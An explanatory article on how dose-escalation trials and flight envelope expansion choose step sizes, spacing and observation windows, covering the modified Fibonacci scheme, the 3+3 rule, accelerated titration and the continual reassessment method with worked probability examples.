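# Step size, dosing intervals and waiting for delayed effects in staged escalation

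## Step size, spacing and observation time in staged escalation

Staged escalation is a way to approach a danger when nobody knows what level of exposure causes harm. Exposure starts low and rises in steps, and someone checks for harm after each step before allowing the next. Doctors work this way when they first give a new drug to people, as do test pilots when they find out how fast a new aircraft can safely fly. AI companies do something similar in a staged release, which gives access to a model, or to larger versions of it, in stages. Some proposals for AI add a waiting period, a minimum time after training before a developer may use the model for a stated purpose.

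Anyone planning an escalation has to set three quantities. The first is the step size, usually stated as a step ratio, which is the next level divided by the present one, so a ratio of 1.33 is a 33% increase. The second is the spacing between people or tests at a single level. The third is the observation window, the fixed time after exposure during which harm counts towards the decision to escalate. Caution has drawbacks in all three. In *Phase I Clinical Trial Design*, Rubinstein and Simon describe the basic conflict of a cancer dose trial, where escalating too fast causes excessive toxicity and escalating too slowly means that patients miss doses that might have helped them.

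### A drug trial and a test wing

Berubicin is a chemotherapy drug designed to cross the blood–brain barrier, which keeps most drugs out of the brain. *Phase I trial and pharmacokinetic study of berubicin (RTA 744)* (Conrad, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the drug's first trial in humans, which ran from 2005 to 2008 in 35 patients with recurrent or untreatable brain cancers. Patients had an infusion on three consecutive days of each 21-day cycle. The starting dose was 1.2 milligrams per square metre of body surface a day. The protocol called for doubling the dose from patient to patient until one had a moderate side effect, then raising it by the smaller, shrinking percentage steps of a modified Fibonacci scheme.

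The dose doubled at each step, from 1.2 to 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6. None of the five patients at the first three levels had a serious reaction. At 9.6, three of seven did, and two of them had a life-threatening shortage of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection. The investigators then lowered the dose to 7.5, where 2 of 20 patients had serious reactions, and stopped there.

Three terms from this trial are used wherever people test doses. A cohort is the group of participants who receive the same dose level. A dose-limiting toxicity is a side effect that the protocol defines in advance as severe enough to limit escalation. For berubicin, these included any life-threatening blood toxicity and a delay of more than seven days in starting the second cycle because the patient had not recovered. The maximum tolerated dose is the highest dose whose rate of dose-limiting toxicity is acceptable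 under the trial's rule, which for berubicin was 7.5. Results from 27 patients suggest that the limit lay in the 28% gap between 7.5 and 9.6, and that the last doubling of the dose went past it.

Trials in healthy volunteers traditionally begin with a single ascending dose design, in which each participant in a cohort gets one dose and the next cohort gets a higher one. A multiple ascending dose design follows, with repeated doses at each level. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) main guidance on first-in-human trials, *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), notes that sponsors increasingly run both parts under one protocol. EMA considers it inappropriate to search for a maximum tolerated dose in healthy people, so sponsors have to set a maximum exposure in the protocol beforehand.

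Flight testers follow much the same procedure but use different terms. The flight envelope is the range of speed, altitude and load within which an aircraft has been cleared to fly. Test teams expand it one test point at a time, where a test point is a set of flight conditions at which they make a planned measurement. One danger outside the envelope is flutter, a self-feeding vibration of the structure in the airflow that can destroy an aircraft within seconds. Engineers watch for it by tracking damping, the rate at which a vibration dies away, because flutter begins where damping falls to zero.

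NASA built a wing to find that point. The Aerostructures Test Wing was 18 inches long, made of fibreglass, foam and carbon fibre, and flew attached to the underside of an F-15. Lind (2003), in *Flight Testing with the Flutterometer*, describes 21 test points over five flights in March and April 2001, at speeds from Mach 0.50 to 0.85 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound). At each test point the pilot flew straight and level for 30 seconds. Actuators on the wing then shook it through a range of frequencies, and engineers on the ground examined the damping before allowing a higher speed.

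Lind, Voracek and colleagues report in *A Flight Test to Demonstrate Flutter and Evaluate the Flutterometer* that the wing was designed to flutter at Mach 0.80 and 10,000 feet. According to Tech Briefs, a magazine of NASA technology, the wing went from stable to unstable in five seconds during a slow acceleration from Mach 0.825 to 0.830, then lost its boom and roughly 30% of its structure. The pieces missed the F-15. NASA gives the final test point as Mach 0.85, so the wing seems to have broken on the way there. The threshold was only roughly known even though the wing was designed to fail at a chosen speed, and the last increase in Mach number before failure was about 0.6%.

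Most programmes hope never to reach the limit of safe operation. NASA's X-59 is an experimental aircraft designed to fly supersonically without a loud boom. In late April, Lockheed Martin's *X-59 is Soaring Through Envelope Expansion* (2026) reported that it had reached about Mach 0.95 after nine flights. It flew at Mach 1.1 on 5 June and a week later at Mach 1.4, the speed its mission requires, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2026). The envelope also includes conditions other than top speed, and after the 25th flight in August, NASA (2026) reported that much of the remaining work was checking these, including low and slow flight.

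### The chance of a clean result

When a check finds nothing, the level may be safe, or too few people may have taken part, or the team may have stopped watching too soon. A short formula distinguishes between these possibilities.

Suppose that a given dose eventually harms a share p of the people who receive it. The time from exposure to the first appearance of the harm is the onset lag, and it varies from person to person. Write F(w) for the share of cases whose onset lag is no longer than the window w. A participant then shows harm inside the window with probability p·F(w), and shows nothing with probability 1 − p·F(w). If n participants respond independently, and the team watches each of them for the whole window, the chance that all n show nothing is

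(1 − p·F(w))^n

If a dose harms 30% of people and every case appears in time, F(w) is 1 and a cohort of three has a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of showing no harm. If only half of the cases appear in time, each participant has an 85% chance of showing no harm. The chance for the whole cohort is then 61%, so the team is more likely to miss the harm than to see it.

Chance that a cohort shows no harm when the true rate is 30%:

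| Participants | All cases appear within the window | Half do | One in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 61% | 91% |
| 6 | 12% | 38% | 83% |
| 10 | 3% | 20% | 74% |

Adding participants can make up for a short observation window only if some cases appear within it. If half of the cases appear in time, a cohort of seven does slightly better than a cohort of three with a complete window. If none appear in time, F(w) is zero and the expression equals 1 for any n, so even a thousand participants with no observed harm would provide no evidence about that harm.

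Rubinstein and Simon calculate in the other direction, from the observed result to the true rate, with no allowance for late cases. After 0 of 3 patients have had a dose-limiting toxicity, they conclude with 90% confidence that the true rate is below 55%. This assurance is weak, and it disappears if half of the cases appear after the observation period. Even a drug that eventually harmed every patient would then have a 12.5% chance of showing no toxicity in three patients during that period, which is more than the 10% that the confidence level permits.

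Small groups of patients can give misleading results even when toxicity isn't delayed. *A Phase 1 Trial of Fimepinostat in Children and Adolescents* reports on a cancer drug that caused dose-limiting toxicity in one of six patients at 45 milligrams per square metre. The investigators recommended that dose for further study and began to enrol more patients at it. The first three of these patients all had dose-limiting toxicities in their first cycle, and the investigators lowered the recommended dose to 35. Across both groups, four of nine patients had dose-limiting toxicities at the higher dose. If that were the true rate, a group of six would have one case or none about 17% of the time, so the first result could plausibly have been due to chance.

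Step size affects the formula through p, because each dose has its own p and a larger step can raise it further before anyone checks for harm. The observation window affects it through F(w). Spacing determines how many people the team exposes before it learns anything. If eight participants take a dose with a 30% rate of harm on the same morning, an average of 2.4 will be harmed, however closely the staff watch.

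Trials therefore use sentinel dosing, which means treating one participant, or one on drug and one on placebo, before the rest of the cohort. EMA expects it in both single-dose and multiple-dose cohorts, and allows exceptions only with a clear scientific rationale. Staggering extends this by leaving a set interval between participants, or small groups of them, within a cohort. If participants are dosed one at a time at interval s, the team has watched the first for 2s and the second for s when the third is dosed. The chance that neither has shown a reaction by then is (1 − p·F(s))·(1 − p·F(2s)), where p is the chance that a participant will react and F(t) is the chance that a reaction, if it occurs, has appeared by time t. So a spacing much shorter than the onset lag gives the team little chance of seeing a reaction before dosing the third participant.

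The formula fits flight testing less well. Repeated runs on one aircraft are not independent draws, and engineers do not want to estimate risk by counting structural failures. Damping helps because it can fall before anything breaks, so engineers can use it to judge how near the danger is. The berubicin protocol had a rough equivalent in its rule that a moderate side effect would end the doubling, but there had been no such warning at the 4.8 dose.

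### Overshooting in size and overshooting in time

An escalation can go past its threshold in two ways, and they call for different precautions.

Overshooting in size happens when a single step lands well above the threshold. A longer wait afterwards does not help the people who took that step; it only gives the harm more time to show. Nor does a longer wait beforehand do much. Had the berubicin investigators watched the patient at 4.8 for a year, or treated fifty more patients at that dose, they would have had a better estimate of p at 4.8. What they needed was p at 9.6. Getting from one to the other takes some assumption about the shape of the curve that relates dose to harm, and here the curve was steep: the observed rate of dose-limiting toxicity went from 10% at 7.5 to 43% at 9.6. (With only seven patients at the higher dose, the second figure is rough.)

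The EMA ties the size of a dose increase to the steepness of the dose-response curve and to how uncertain the estimate of that steepness is. It also considers whether staff can reliably detect an adverse effect before it becomes serious or irreversible. A large step is more acceptable when the early signs are mild and easy to measure. Leaving time between participants also limits the harm from too large a step, since fewer people receive the dose before the first reaction appears.

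Overshooting in time can happen even with small steps, when harm has already begun but shows only after further steps. EMA gives the example of a protocol that requires 48 hours of safety data from each participant, followed by a significant event seven days after dosing. Suppose that the trial raised the dose by 33% as soon as each 48-hour window closed. New cohorts would start on days 2, 4 and 6. When the first case appeared on day 7, the latest cohort would already have received 2.35 times the dose that caused it, and everyone in the three later cohorts might have the same harm without showing it yet. EMA asks sponsors to review the data from all previous cohorts cumulatively at each decision, which ensures that a late event counts once it has occurred, but this review cannot detect an event before it occurs.

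The berubicin trial had a gap of this kind. Berubicin is an anthracycline, a class of drugs that can damage the heart, and the investigators examined patients' hearts after every cycle. But only events in the first 21-day cycle counted as dose-limiting toxicities, and some patients received up to nine cycles, or about six months of treatment. Heart damage in the fifth cycle would not have met the definition that governed escalation, though Conrad and colleagues found none.

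The standard rule in cancer trials is to count only first-cycle harm, and some evidence supports it. Rubinstein and Simon cite an analysis of 20 such trials, of which only three showed any sign that toxicity accumulated over repeated courses. This is reassuring about cumulative harm from chemotherapy of that period, but less so about drugs that act by other routes.

The size of an overshoot in time depends on the pace of the whole escalation. A team that moves up as soon as each window closes will take about L/w further steps before the harm appears, where L is the onset lag and w is the length of the window. If each step multiplies the dose by r, the team will by then have multiplied the harmful dose by r raised to that number. Smaller steps reduce this multiple if the window stays the same, but shortening the window to compensate can cancel the benefit. In EMA's example, a trial that doubled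 its dose every eight days would still have been at the harmful level when the day-7 event arrived, while the trial with 33% steps every two days had more than doubled it. However, the doubling trial would have risked going straight from 4.8 to 9.6.

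## Fixed dose increments and the modified Fibonacci sequence

The berubicin protocol would have switched from doubling to a modified Fibonacci scheme after the first moderate side effect. This scheme usually raises the dose by 100% at the first step, then by 67%, 50% and 40%, and by 33% at every step after that. Investigators fix the dose levels in the protocol before anyone takes the drug, and use each cohort's results only to decide whether to move up to the next level.

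### Schneiderman's search and the percentages used today

The scheme goes back to *Mouse to Man* (1967), in which Schneiderman, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, asked how doctors should raise the dose of a new cancer drug from one presumed safe to one that works. Animal experiments often search for a dose by moving up and down and overshooting. That would be unethical in people, so the dose had to approach its target from below.

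One existing suggestion was to start at a dose d, pick a small interval Δ, and proceed through d + Δ, d + 2Δ, d + 4Δ and d + 8Δ. Many physicians thought this too risky because the growing steps could jump to a very toxic dose. Schneiderman preferred to adapt a search method that the mathematician Richard Bellman had described in another context. Investigators would choose a starting dose, a highest possible dose and the number of steps between them. They would then take a run of Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, and use the gaps between them in reverse order to set the dose steps.

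For example, the gaps in 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Five steps from a dose of 10 to 100 would therefore follow these proportions in reverse, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which gives doses of 10, 47.5, 70, 85, 92.5 and 100. The first step raises the dose nearly fivefold, and the last raises it by 8%.

The percentages used today are not in Schneiderman's paper and do not follow from this method. Starting from a dose of 10, they give doses of 20, 33, 50, 70 and 93. The percentages shrink, but the amount added grows from 10 at the first step to 23 at the fifth, whereas in Schneiderman's version the amount added shrinks. Rubinstein and Simon credit Schneiderman with the idea of decreasing increments but do not explain where the present figures came from.

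The modern percentages aren't Fibonacci's either. The true sequence doubles once, rises by 50%, then by 67%, 60% and 63%, and soon settles at about 62% a step. By the twelfth level the dose would be 233 times the starting dose, against about 50 times for the modified sequence. In its natural order, the Fibonacci sequence resembles the plan that worried physicians in the 1960s. If Δ equals the starting dose, that plan gives doses of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, compared with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 for Fibonacci. The modern percentages have a simpler pattern. They are 2/2, 2/3, 2/4, 2/5 and 2/6, so the first six doses are in proportion to the triangular numbers 3, 6, 10, 15, 21 and 28.

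The modern version avoids a difficulty that Schneiderman could not resolve. If patients reached his "highest possible" dose without toxicity, investigators would have to set a new ceiling and begin another search. The first increase in the new search would almost always be larger than the last increase in the old one, which is hard to defend in a programme meant to raise doses gradually. A sequence whose increments settle at 33% has no ceiling and can continue for as long as patients tolerate the drug.

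### Why the steps shrink

Early doses should be far below the harmful range, so large increases there are relatively safe and mean fewer patients receive ineffective doses. Later increases need more care because the doses are closer to the limit. This reasoning depends on predicting where the limit is, which for chemotherapy is done using mice. Rubinstein and Simon report that the dose that kills 10% of mice, measured per square metre of body surface, is roughly equal to the maximum tolerated dose in humans. Trials start at a tenth of that mouse dose, or at a third of the corresponding dose in beagles if that is lower.

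If the prediction is right, the usual percentages cover the distance in five or six steps:

0.10 × 2 × 1.67 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.33 = 0.93

The fifth step reaches 93% of the tolerable dose, and a sixth would reach 124%. Constant steps of 33% would need eight increases to get as close. Doubling would reach 80% in three steps, but the fourth would reach 160%.

Predictions of the tolerable dose are often wrong, however, and the increases shrink with each step no matter how far the trial still is from that dose. Humans tolerate five times the mouse figure for doxorubicin, a common chemotherapy drug, because they clear it from the body much faster. A trial starting at a tenth of the mouse figure would start at 2% of the tolerable dose. After five steps it would have reached only 19%, and it would need six more increases of 33% to get there.

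An error in the other direction is more dangerous. If humans tolerate only a fifth of the predicted dose, the starting dose is already half the tolerable one, the first doubling reaches the limit, and the next step exceeds it by 67%. The largest increases come early, when this trial needs small ones. Investigators test a second species partly for this reason. In a review of roughly 90 drugs, mouse data alone did not safely predict the human limit for about 20% of them.

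Actual trials have varied widely in length. *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009) lists the first human trials of cancer drugs that US regulators later approved. Twelve of these trials tested chemotherapy drugs under the traditional cohort rule, known as 3+3. Three patients get a dose, and if none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose. Escalation stops once two patients at a level have had a dose-limiting toxicity.

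The schedule was designed for five or six steps after the starting dose, which makes six or seven dose levels. Only one of the twelve trials, of vinorelbine, had six or seven. Six trials had four or five levels, and the other five had between nine and fifteen. Differences in step size may explain part of this variation, and two of the trials with four or five levels tested new formulations of older drugs, whose limits were easier to guess.

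There is also little evidence for these particular percentages. When Simon and other colleagues compared trial designs by simulation, they used constant 40% steps in their standard design because they saw no real justification for the Fibonacci steps.

### What trials meant by "modified Fibonacci"

Investigators have used the name "modified Fibonacci" for a wide range of dosing practices. Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, set out to find which doses such trials had used. They drew on a database of 327 dose-finding trials published in five cancer journals between January 1997 and December 2008, kept the single-drug trials, and sorted them by how the investigators had chosen the dose steps.

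The paper's abstract reports that 81 of 198 trials (41%) used a modified Fibonacci sequence, but its results section reports 92 of 197, which it rounds to 46%. The paper does not explain the difference. The sequence was the most common method on either count. Another 63 trials used large fixed steps, including most of the accelerated titration designs, in which the dose rises quickly until toxicity appears. The dose figures below come from the 81 modified Fibonacci trials counted in the abstract.

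For each of the 81 trials, Penel and Kramar expressed every dose as a multiple of the starting dose. They followed the doses that successive cohorts actually received, including occasional reductions, so some values are below 1. They then calculated the median step ratio at each level.

| Dose level | True Fibonacci ratio | Usual modified ratio | Median ratio in trials | Trials reaching level | Lowest and highest dose (start = 1) |
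|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 81 | 0.80–10 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 77 | 0.80–3.33 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 67 | 0.97–10 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 58 | 1.20–33.3 |
| 6 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 43 | 0.90–56.3 |
| 7 | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 32 | 1.86–80 |
| 8 | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 19 | 6.67–128 |
| 9 | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 13 | 13.3–256 |
| 10 | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 7 | 18–512 |
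| 11 | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 5 | 23.5–1,024 |
| 12 | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 3 | 35.8–2,048 |

The typical trial escalated more cautiously than the name implies. It doubled the dose once, then raised it by 50%, then by about a third at each later step. At the fifth level the median dose was 5.3 times the starting dose, compared with 7 times under the usual percentages and 8 times under the true sequence. The last few rows are based on very few trials, which are probably not typical because a trial reaches a tenth level only if it started far below the limit or took small steps.

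The spread of doses across trials matters more than the median. From the eighth level to the twelfth, the highest doses in any trial are 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 times the starting dose, which are the multiples a trial would reach by doubling at every step. At least one trial described by its investigators as modified Fibonacci therefore seems to have doubled its dose up to eleven times. In 13 of the 81 trials (16%), at least one increase was well above the planned one, for example by more than 50%.

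Some of the extremes are unreliable, though. The abstract gives a range of step ratios from 0.80 to 2.08, but the discussion gives changes from −20% to +208.3%, and an increase of 208.3% is a ratio of 3.08. Neither range fits the tenfold dose at the second level. At the third level the mean dose, 4.08, is higher than the maximum, 3.33, which is impossible. These errors don't change the conclusion that the name covers more than one sequence.

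Descriptions of the sequence also vary. Penel and Kramar omit the 40% step and go from 50% to 33%, while Le Tourneau and colleagues keep it and give the later steps as 30–35%. *A Population-Based Clinical Trial of Irinotecan and Carboplatin* uses "modified Fibonacci" for the rule about treating three patients at a time, which governs how many people receive a dose, not the size of the next dose.

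Penel and Kramar conclude that the term "modified Fibonacci" is too vague and that researchers should stop using it. They recommend that each trial report state every dose level precisely instead, and they cite a 2006 letter by G. A. Omura in support. It was Omura's second letter to a cancer journal about Fibonacci and dose finding, after one to a different journal in 2003.

They also suggest that the method lasted because it was one of the first described, looks cautious, and is easy for patients and ethics committees to understand. It also needs no statistical modelling or rapid laboratory work during the trial. These are real advantages for a small hospital team, but another fixed list of doses would be just as convenient.

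### How steepness changes the right step

A 33% increase may be timid for one drug and reckless for another, depending on how quickly toxicity rises with dose. Statisticians commonly describe this relation with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. One version is

logit p = a + b·ln(dose)

Here p is the share of patients who have a dose-limiting toxicity, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The constant a sets the position of the curve, and b sets its steepness. Multiplying the dose by a step ratio r multiplies the odds by r^b.

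Suppose the current dose causes toxicity in 10% of patients, which is odds of 1 to 9. If b is 2, doubling the dose multiplies the odds by 4, giving odds of 4 to 9 and a toxicity rate of 31%. If b is 4, doubling the dose multiplies the odds by 16, and the rate rises to 64%.

Rate of toxicity after one step from a dose at which it is 10%:

| Increase in dose | b = 2 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31% | 64% |
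| 67% | 24% | 46% |
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 40% | 18% | 30% |
| 33% | 16% | 26% |

The 3+3 rule offers limited protection against too large a dose step. By Rubinstein and Simon's calculation, a dose with a true dose-limiting toxicity rate of 10% passes the rule 91% of the time, so the trial will usually go on to the next dose. If the next dose has a rate of 64%, an average of 1.9 of its first three patients will have a dose-limiting toxicity. The rule will almost certainly stop the escalation then, but only after those patients have taken the drug.

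An investigator who knew b could calculate the largest acceptable step. Cancer trials typically accept a toxicity rate of 20% to 33%. If the rate is 10% at the current dose and must not exceed a third at the next, the odds of toxicity can rise from 1/9 to 1/2, a factor of 4.5. The largest step ratio is then 4.5 raised to the power 1/b, which allows the dose to rise by 112% if b is 2 but by only 46% if b is 4.

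The same curve gives a better reason to shrink steps than any number sequence does. If b is 4 and the current dose has a 1% rate of toxicity, doubling the dose raises the rate to 14%, which many cancer trials would accept. If the current rate is 10%, doubling the dose raises it to 64%. Steps should therefore shrink as the current rate of toxicity rises, but investigators can learn very little from a cohort of three patients about whether that rate is 1% or 10%.

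Some drugs may have even steeper dose-toxicity curves. The rise in berubicin's toxicity between its last two doses would put b at nearly 8. With a curve that steep, even a 33% step from the lower dose would have given a toxicity rate of about 50%. This rough estimate suggests that even the smallest step in the usual sequence can raise toxicity sharply for some drugs.

Nobody knows b before a first trial in humans, and animal data are only a guide to it. Schneiderman raised this problem for the starting dose in 1967. Doctors were using a tenth of the animal dose by body weight, or a third by surface area, because experience suggested that these fractions were usually safe. Schneiderman pointed out that any such fraction depends on an assumption about the slope of the curve, and wanted investigators to state that assumption so that they could change the fraction when a drug's slope was different.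 Fixed percentage increments depend on a similar assumption for every later dose.

Fixed dose increments still often give tolerable results. Rubinstein and Simon report simulations of the standard design across a wide variety of curves. In about 85–90% of cases, the selected dose had a true toxicity rate of roughly 10–45%. This broad range describes only the dose selected at the end of the trial, and some patients will have received higher doses during it.

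### Increments in healthy volunteers

Healthy volunteers have no disease for the drug to treat, so the main reason for moving quickly through low doses doesn't apply. Escalation also stops at a different point, the sponsor's preset maximum exposure, which under EMA's rules should generally lie within the range at which the drug has its intended effect. For example, if a drug works by blocking certain receptors, there is usually little reason to continue once it has blocked nearly all of them.

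EMA's guideline, in effect since February 2018, requires the protocol to state the largest dose increase allowed between cohorts and the maximum number of cohorts, but it prescribes no sequence or standard multiple. Together with the starting dose, these two figures limit the highest dose the trial can reach. With six cohorts, a trial that may double its dose each time can reach 32 times the starting dose, while one that may triple it can reach 243 times. For each dose level, the sponsor should also estimate how much of the drug will reach the body and what harmful effects it might have.

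Animal and laboratory data guide the first choice of increments. The table above shows why EMA considers both steepness and the uncertainty about it. If b could be either 2 or 4, doubling a dose that has a 10% rate could raise the rate to 31% or 64%, and planning for the average would not protect volunteers from the worse case.

EMA treats exposure, the amount of drug in the body over time, as more informative than the dose itself, and the two need not rise in proportion. When a drug saturates the enzymes that break it down, each extra milligram stays in the body longer and exposure rises faster than the dose. Suppose that exposure rises with the dose to the power 1.5. Doubling the dose then multiplies exposure by 2.8, and a sponsor who wants only to double exposure can raise the dose by at most 59%. In the earlier formula, this multiplies b by 1.5. A drug with a b of 2 for exposure has a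 b of 3 for dose, so doubling the dose raises toxicity from 10% to 47% instead of 31%.

For this reason EMA advises smaller increments where exposure may rise disproportionately, particularly in the later parts of a trial. Exposure can also level off if the gut stops absorbing more of a drug. A higher dose then adds little exposure, so the sponsor should take the plateau into account when choosing further steps.

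EMA's criterion of early detection can justify larger dose steps for one drug than for another with an identical dose-toxicity curve. The first drug might raise the level of a liver enzyme in the blood well before it damages the liver, so staff could notice that a step was slightly too large and stop. The other might give no sign until a volunteer's heart rhythm failed.

EMA also expects sponsors to revise the plan as results come in. If exposure or side effects in the first cohorts differ substantially from the predictions, the remaining dose levels may need to change. The protocol can set out criteria for such changes. A change outside those criteria may require a substantial amendment, which regulators have to approve.

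## Dose steps set by results during the trial

Under the 3+3 rule, a cohort's results determine whether the dose goes up, but not by how much. Once two of the three to six patients at a level have a dose-limiting toxicity, investigators return to the level below and bring the number treated there to six. If no more than one of the six has a dose-limiting toxicity, that dose is the maximum tolerated dose.

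The rule needs no calculation during the trial, but with so few patients chance plays a large part. Rubinstein and Simon give the probability that investigators will stop at a dose, depending on its true rate of dose-limiting toxicity:

| True rate | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping | 9% | 29% | 51% | 69% | 83% | 92% |

At a true rate of 30%, which many cancer trials would accept, a trial has about a 50% chance of stopping. The chance of stopping also accumulates across levels. If three successive levels have true rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, a trial has only a 32% chance of getting past all of them. Smaller steps add levels, and therefore chances to stop early, so the final dose depends partly on how the investigators spaced the doses.

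The rule also leaves out most of what doctors observe. Paoletti, Ezzalfani and Le Tourneau (2015), in *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, cite a database of 54 trials with 25,000 adverse events possibly related to treatment. Only 161 of these, the dose-limiting toxicities, counted in setting the maximum tolerated dose.

### Accelerated titration

In 1989 the statistician B. E. Storer suggested treating one patient per level until the first dose-limiting toxicity, then switching to larger cohorts. *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Simon, Freidlin and colleagues, 1997) presents three designs building on this idea and compares them with a standard one. All four use dose levels 40% apart.

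In design 1, the standard, investigators follow the 3+3 rule from the start. In designs 2 to 4 they begin with a fast phase of one patient per level, and in designs 3 and 4 they also move up two levels at a time, which nearly doubles the dose (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). The fast phase ends at the first dose-limiting toxicity or the second moderate side effect. In designs 2 and 3, only harm in a patient's first course of treatment counts, while in design 4 harm in any course counts. Investigators then treat two more patients at the dose that ended the fast phase and continue under the 3+3 rule with 40% steps.

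Simon and colleagues allowed one moderate side effect because in very ill patients it is often hard to tell whether the drug or the disease caused it. They also tested two ways of dosing patients who stay for further courses. Under option A, a patient's dose can only stay the same or fall. Under option B, it rises if the last course caused no more than mild toxicity.

Nobody can rerun a finished trial under different rules, so the team fitted a model to 20 real trials of nine drugs and simulated 1,000 new trials from each. The model gives each patient a toxicity score for each course:

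y = ln(d + cD) + s + e

Here d is the dose in the present course and D is the total from earlier courses. The constant c sets how much those earlier doses still matter, s is the patient's sensitivity, and e is random variation between courses. Toxicity becomes moderate, then dose-limiting, then life-threatening as y rises past three thresholds.

The table shows the average simulated trial, with each patient staying for three courses and classified by the worst toxicity in any of them:

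| Design | Patients | None or mild | Dose-limiting (grade 3) | Life-threatening (grade 4) | Share with grade 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: 3+3 throughout | 39.9 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 18% |
| 2B: one patient per level, 40% steps | 24.4 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 38% |
| 3B: one patient per level, doubled steps | 20.7 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 53% |
| 4B: as 3B, but harm in any course counts | 21.2 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 45% |

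Simon and colleagues regard patients with no more than mild toxicity as under-treated. Compared with the standard design, 4B has about 18 fewer of them per trial and two more patients with grade 3 or 4 toxicity. Rubinstein and Simon call such increases very small, which is fair as a count per trial. However, someone deciding whether to enrol would care more about the last column, where the risk more than doubles. (Part of that rise comes simply from removing patients whose doses were too low to hurt them.)

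Counting harm in later courses reduces the number of patients with life-threatening toxicity from 4.3 to 3.2 and adds only half a patient to the average trial. Design 2B may save less time than its small size suggests. It needs slightly more cohorts than the standard design because it sometimes raises the dose too far and has to lower it again, so it shortens a trial only when patients are slow to enrol.

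The fast phase is safest when moderate side effects appear at much lower doses than dangerous ones, and fitted models show that this gap varies between drugs. In one trial of chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, the typical patient had a 50% chance of a moderate side effect at about a fifth of the dose that gave a 50% chance of a dose-limiting one. In one trial of 9-aminocamptothecin, an 18% dose increase was enough to go from a 50% chance of a moderate side effect to a 50% chance of a dose-limiting one, and a 34% increase was enough to reach a 50% chance of life-threatening toxicity. A single 40% step could therefore skip the whole range of doses at which moderate side effects would give warning.

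For three of the 20 trials, all with very steep curves, designs 2 and 4 raised the expected number of patients with life-threatening toxicity by more than three. For twelve others, they raised it by at most one.

Experience with patients has been fairly reassuring. Dancey, Freidlin and Rubinstein (2006), in *Accelerated titration designs*, found 36 published trials of this type, with 911 patients. In four trials, the fast phase exceeded the dose that investigators eventually recommended. Toxicity killed 13 patients, one of them during a fast phase. Dancey and colleagues caution that a fast start may have led to more overdosing later, and the median trial treated six patients above the recommended dose.

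The drugs in these trials were not a random sample, because investigators favoured familiar chemical classes and biological agents with little risk of severe, irreversible organ damage. Many investigators also changed the rules, most often by reducing the later dose steps from 40% to 15–30%. Dancey and colleagues suggest other designs for drugs that have steep toxicity curves, have irreversible effects or caused unexplained deaths in animals.

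### The continual reassessment method

In 1990 O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed choosing each patient's dose from an estimated curve of toxicity against dose. Their continual reassessment method begins with the investigators' guesses about how toxic each dose is. After each result, a statistician updates the whole curve, and the next patient gets the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is closest to a target, usually 20–30%.

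Rubinstein and Simon explain the method with a simple version by Goodman and colleagues:

logit p = 3 + θx

Each dose level has a fixed number x, and a single unknown, θ, governs the whole curve. Before the trial, θ has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the values of x are set so that θ = 1 reproduces the investigators' guesses. Bayes' theorem then gives more weight to values of θ that fit the results.

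Suppose that the target is 20% and the guesses for six levels are those in the second column below. Under the original method the first patient gets level 3. Recalculating the curve with the new mean of θ gives these estimates:

| Level | Initial guess | If the first patient tolerates level 3 | If the first patient has a dose-limiting toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.6% | 75% |
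| 3 | 20% | 2% | 81% |
| 4 | 35% | 7% | 84% |
| 5 | 50% | 16% | 87% |
| 6 | 70% | 41% | 90% |

If the first patient tolerates the drug, level 5 becomes the dose with an estimated toxicity rate closest to 20%. After that one result, the second patient would skip level 4 and take a dose the investigators had expected to harm half of patients. If the first patient has a toxicity instead, even the lowest dose looks far too dangerous. The estimates move so much because the starting distribution is very wide. Before anyone takes the drug, it gives about a one-in-three chance that the true toxicity rate at level 3 is above 75%.

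O'Quigley's simulations suggested that the method did not significantly increase the risk to patients. Korn and colleagues disagreed in 1994. In their simulations, patients were much more likely than under the standard design to get doses above the maximum tolerated dose, sometimes by two levels or more, where toxicity could be more serious as well as more frequent. They traced this to giving every patient the dose currently estimated to be best, including the first patients, when the curve was mostly guesswork.

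Statisticians proposed several fixes. Goodman and colleagues started at the usual low dose and let the dose rise by at most one level at a time. In the example above, this would rule out the jump from level 3 to level 5. The size of each increase still depends on how far apart the investigators space the levels, and Goodman and colleagues gave no guidance on spacing. Potter instead raised the dose by 50% at each step until the first dose-limiting toxicity, and only then fitted a curve to the trial's own data. All of these versions also went back to cohorts of three, so that more results came in between updates.

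Babb and colleagues' method, escalation with overdose control, gives patients the dose that has only a 25% chance of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose. The best estimate of the maximum tolerated dose has about an even chance of being too high.

This makes the safety margin depend on how much the investigators know. Suppose their best estimate is 100 milligrams and their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the permitted dose is 71 milligrams. If later results reduce the standard deviation to 0.2 and leave the estimate unchanged, the permitted dose rises to 87 milligrams.

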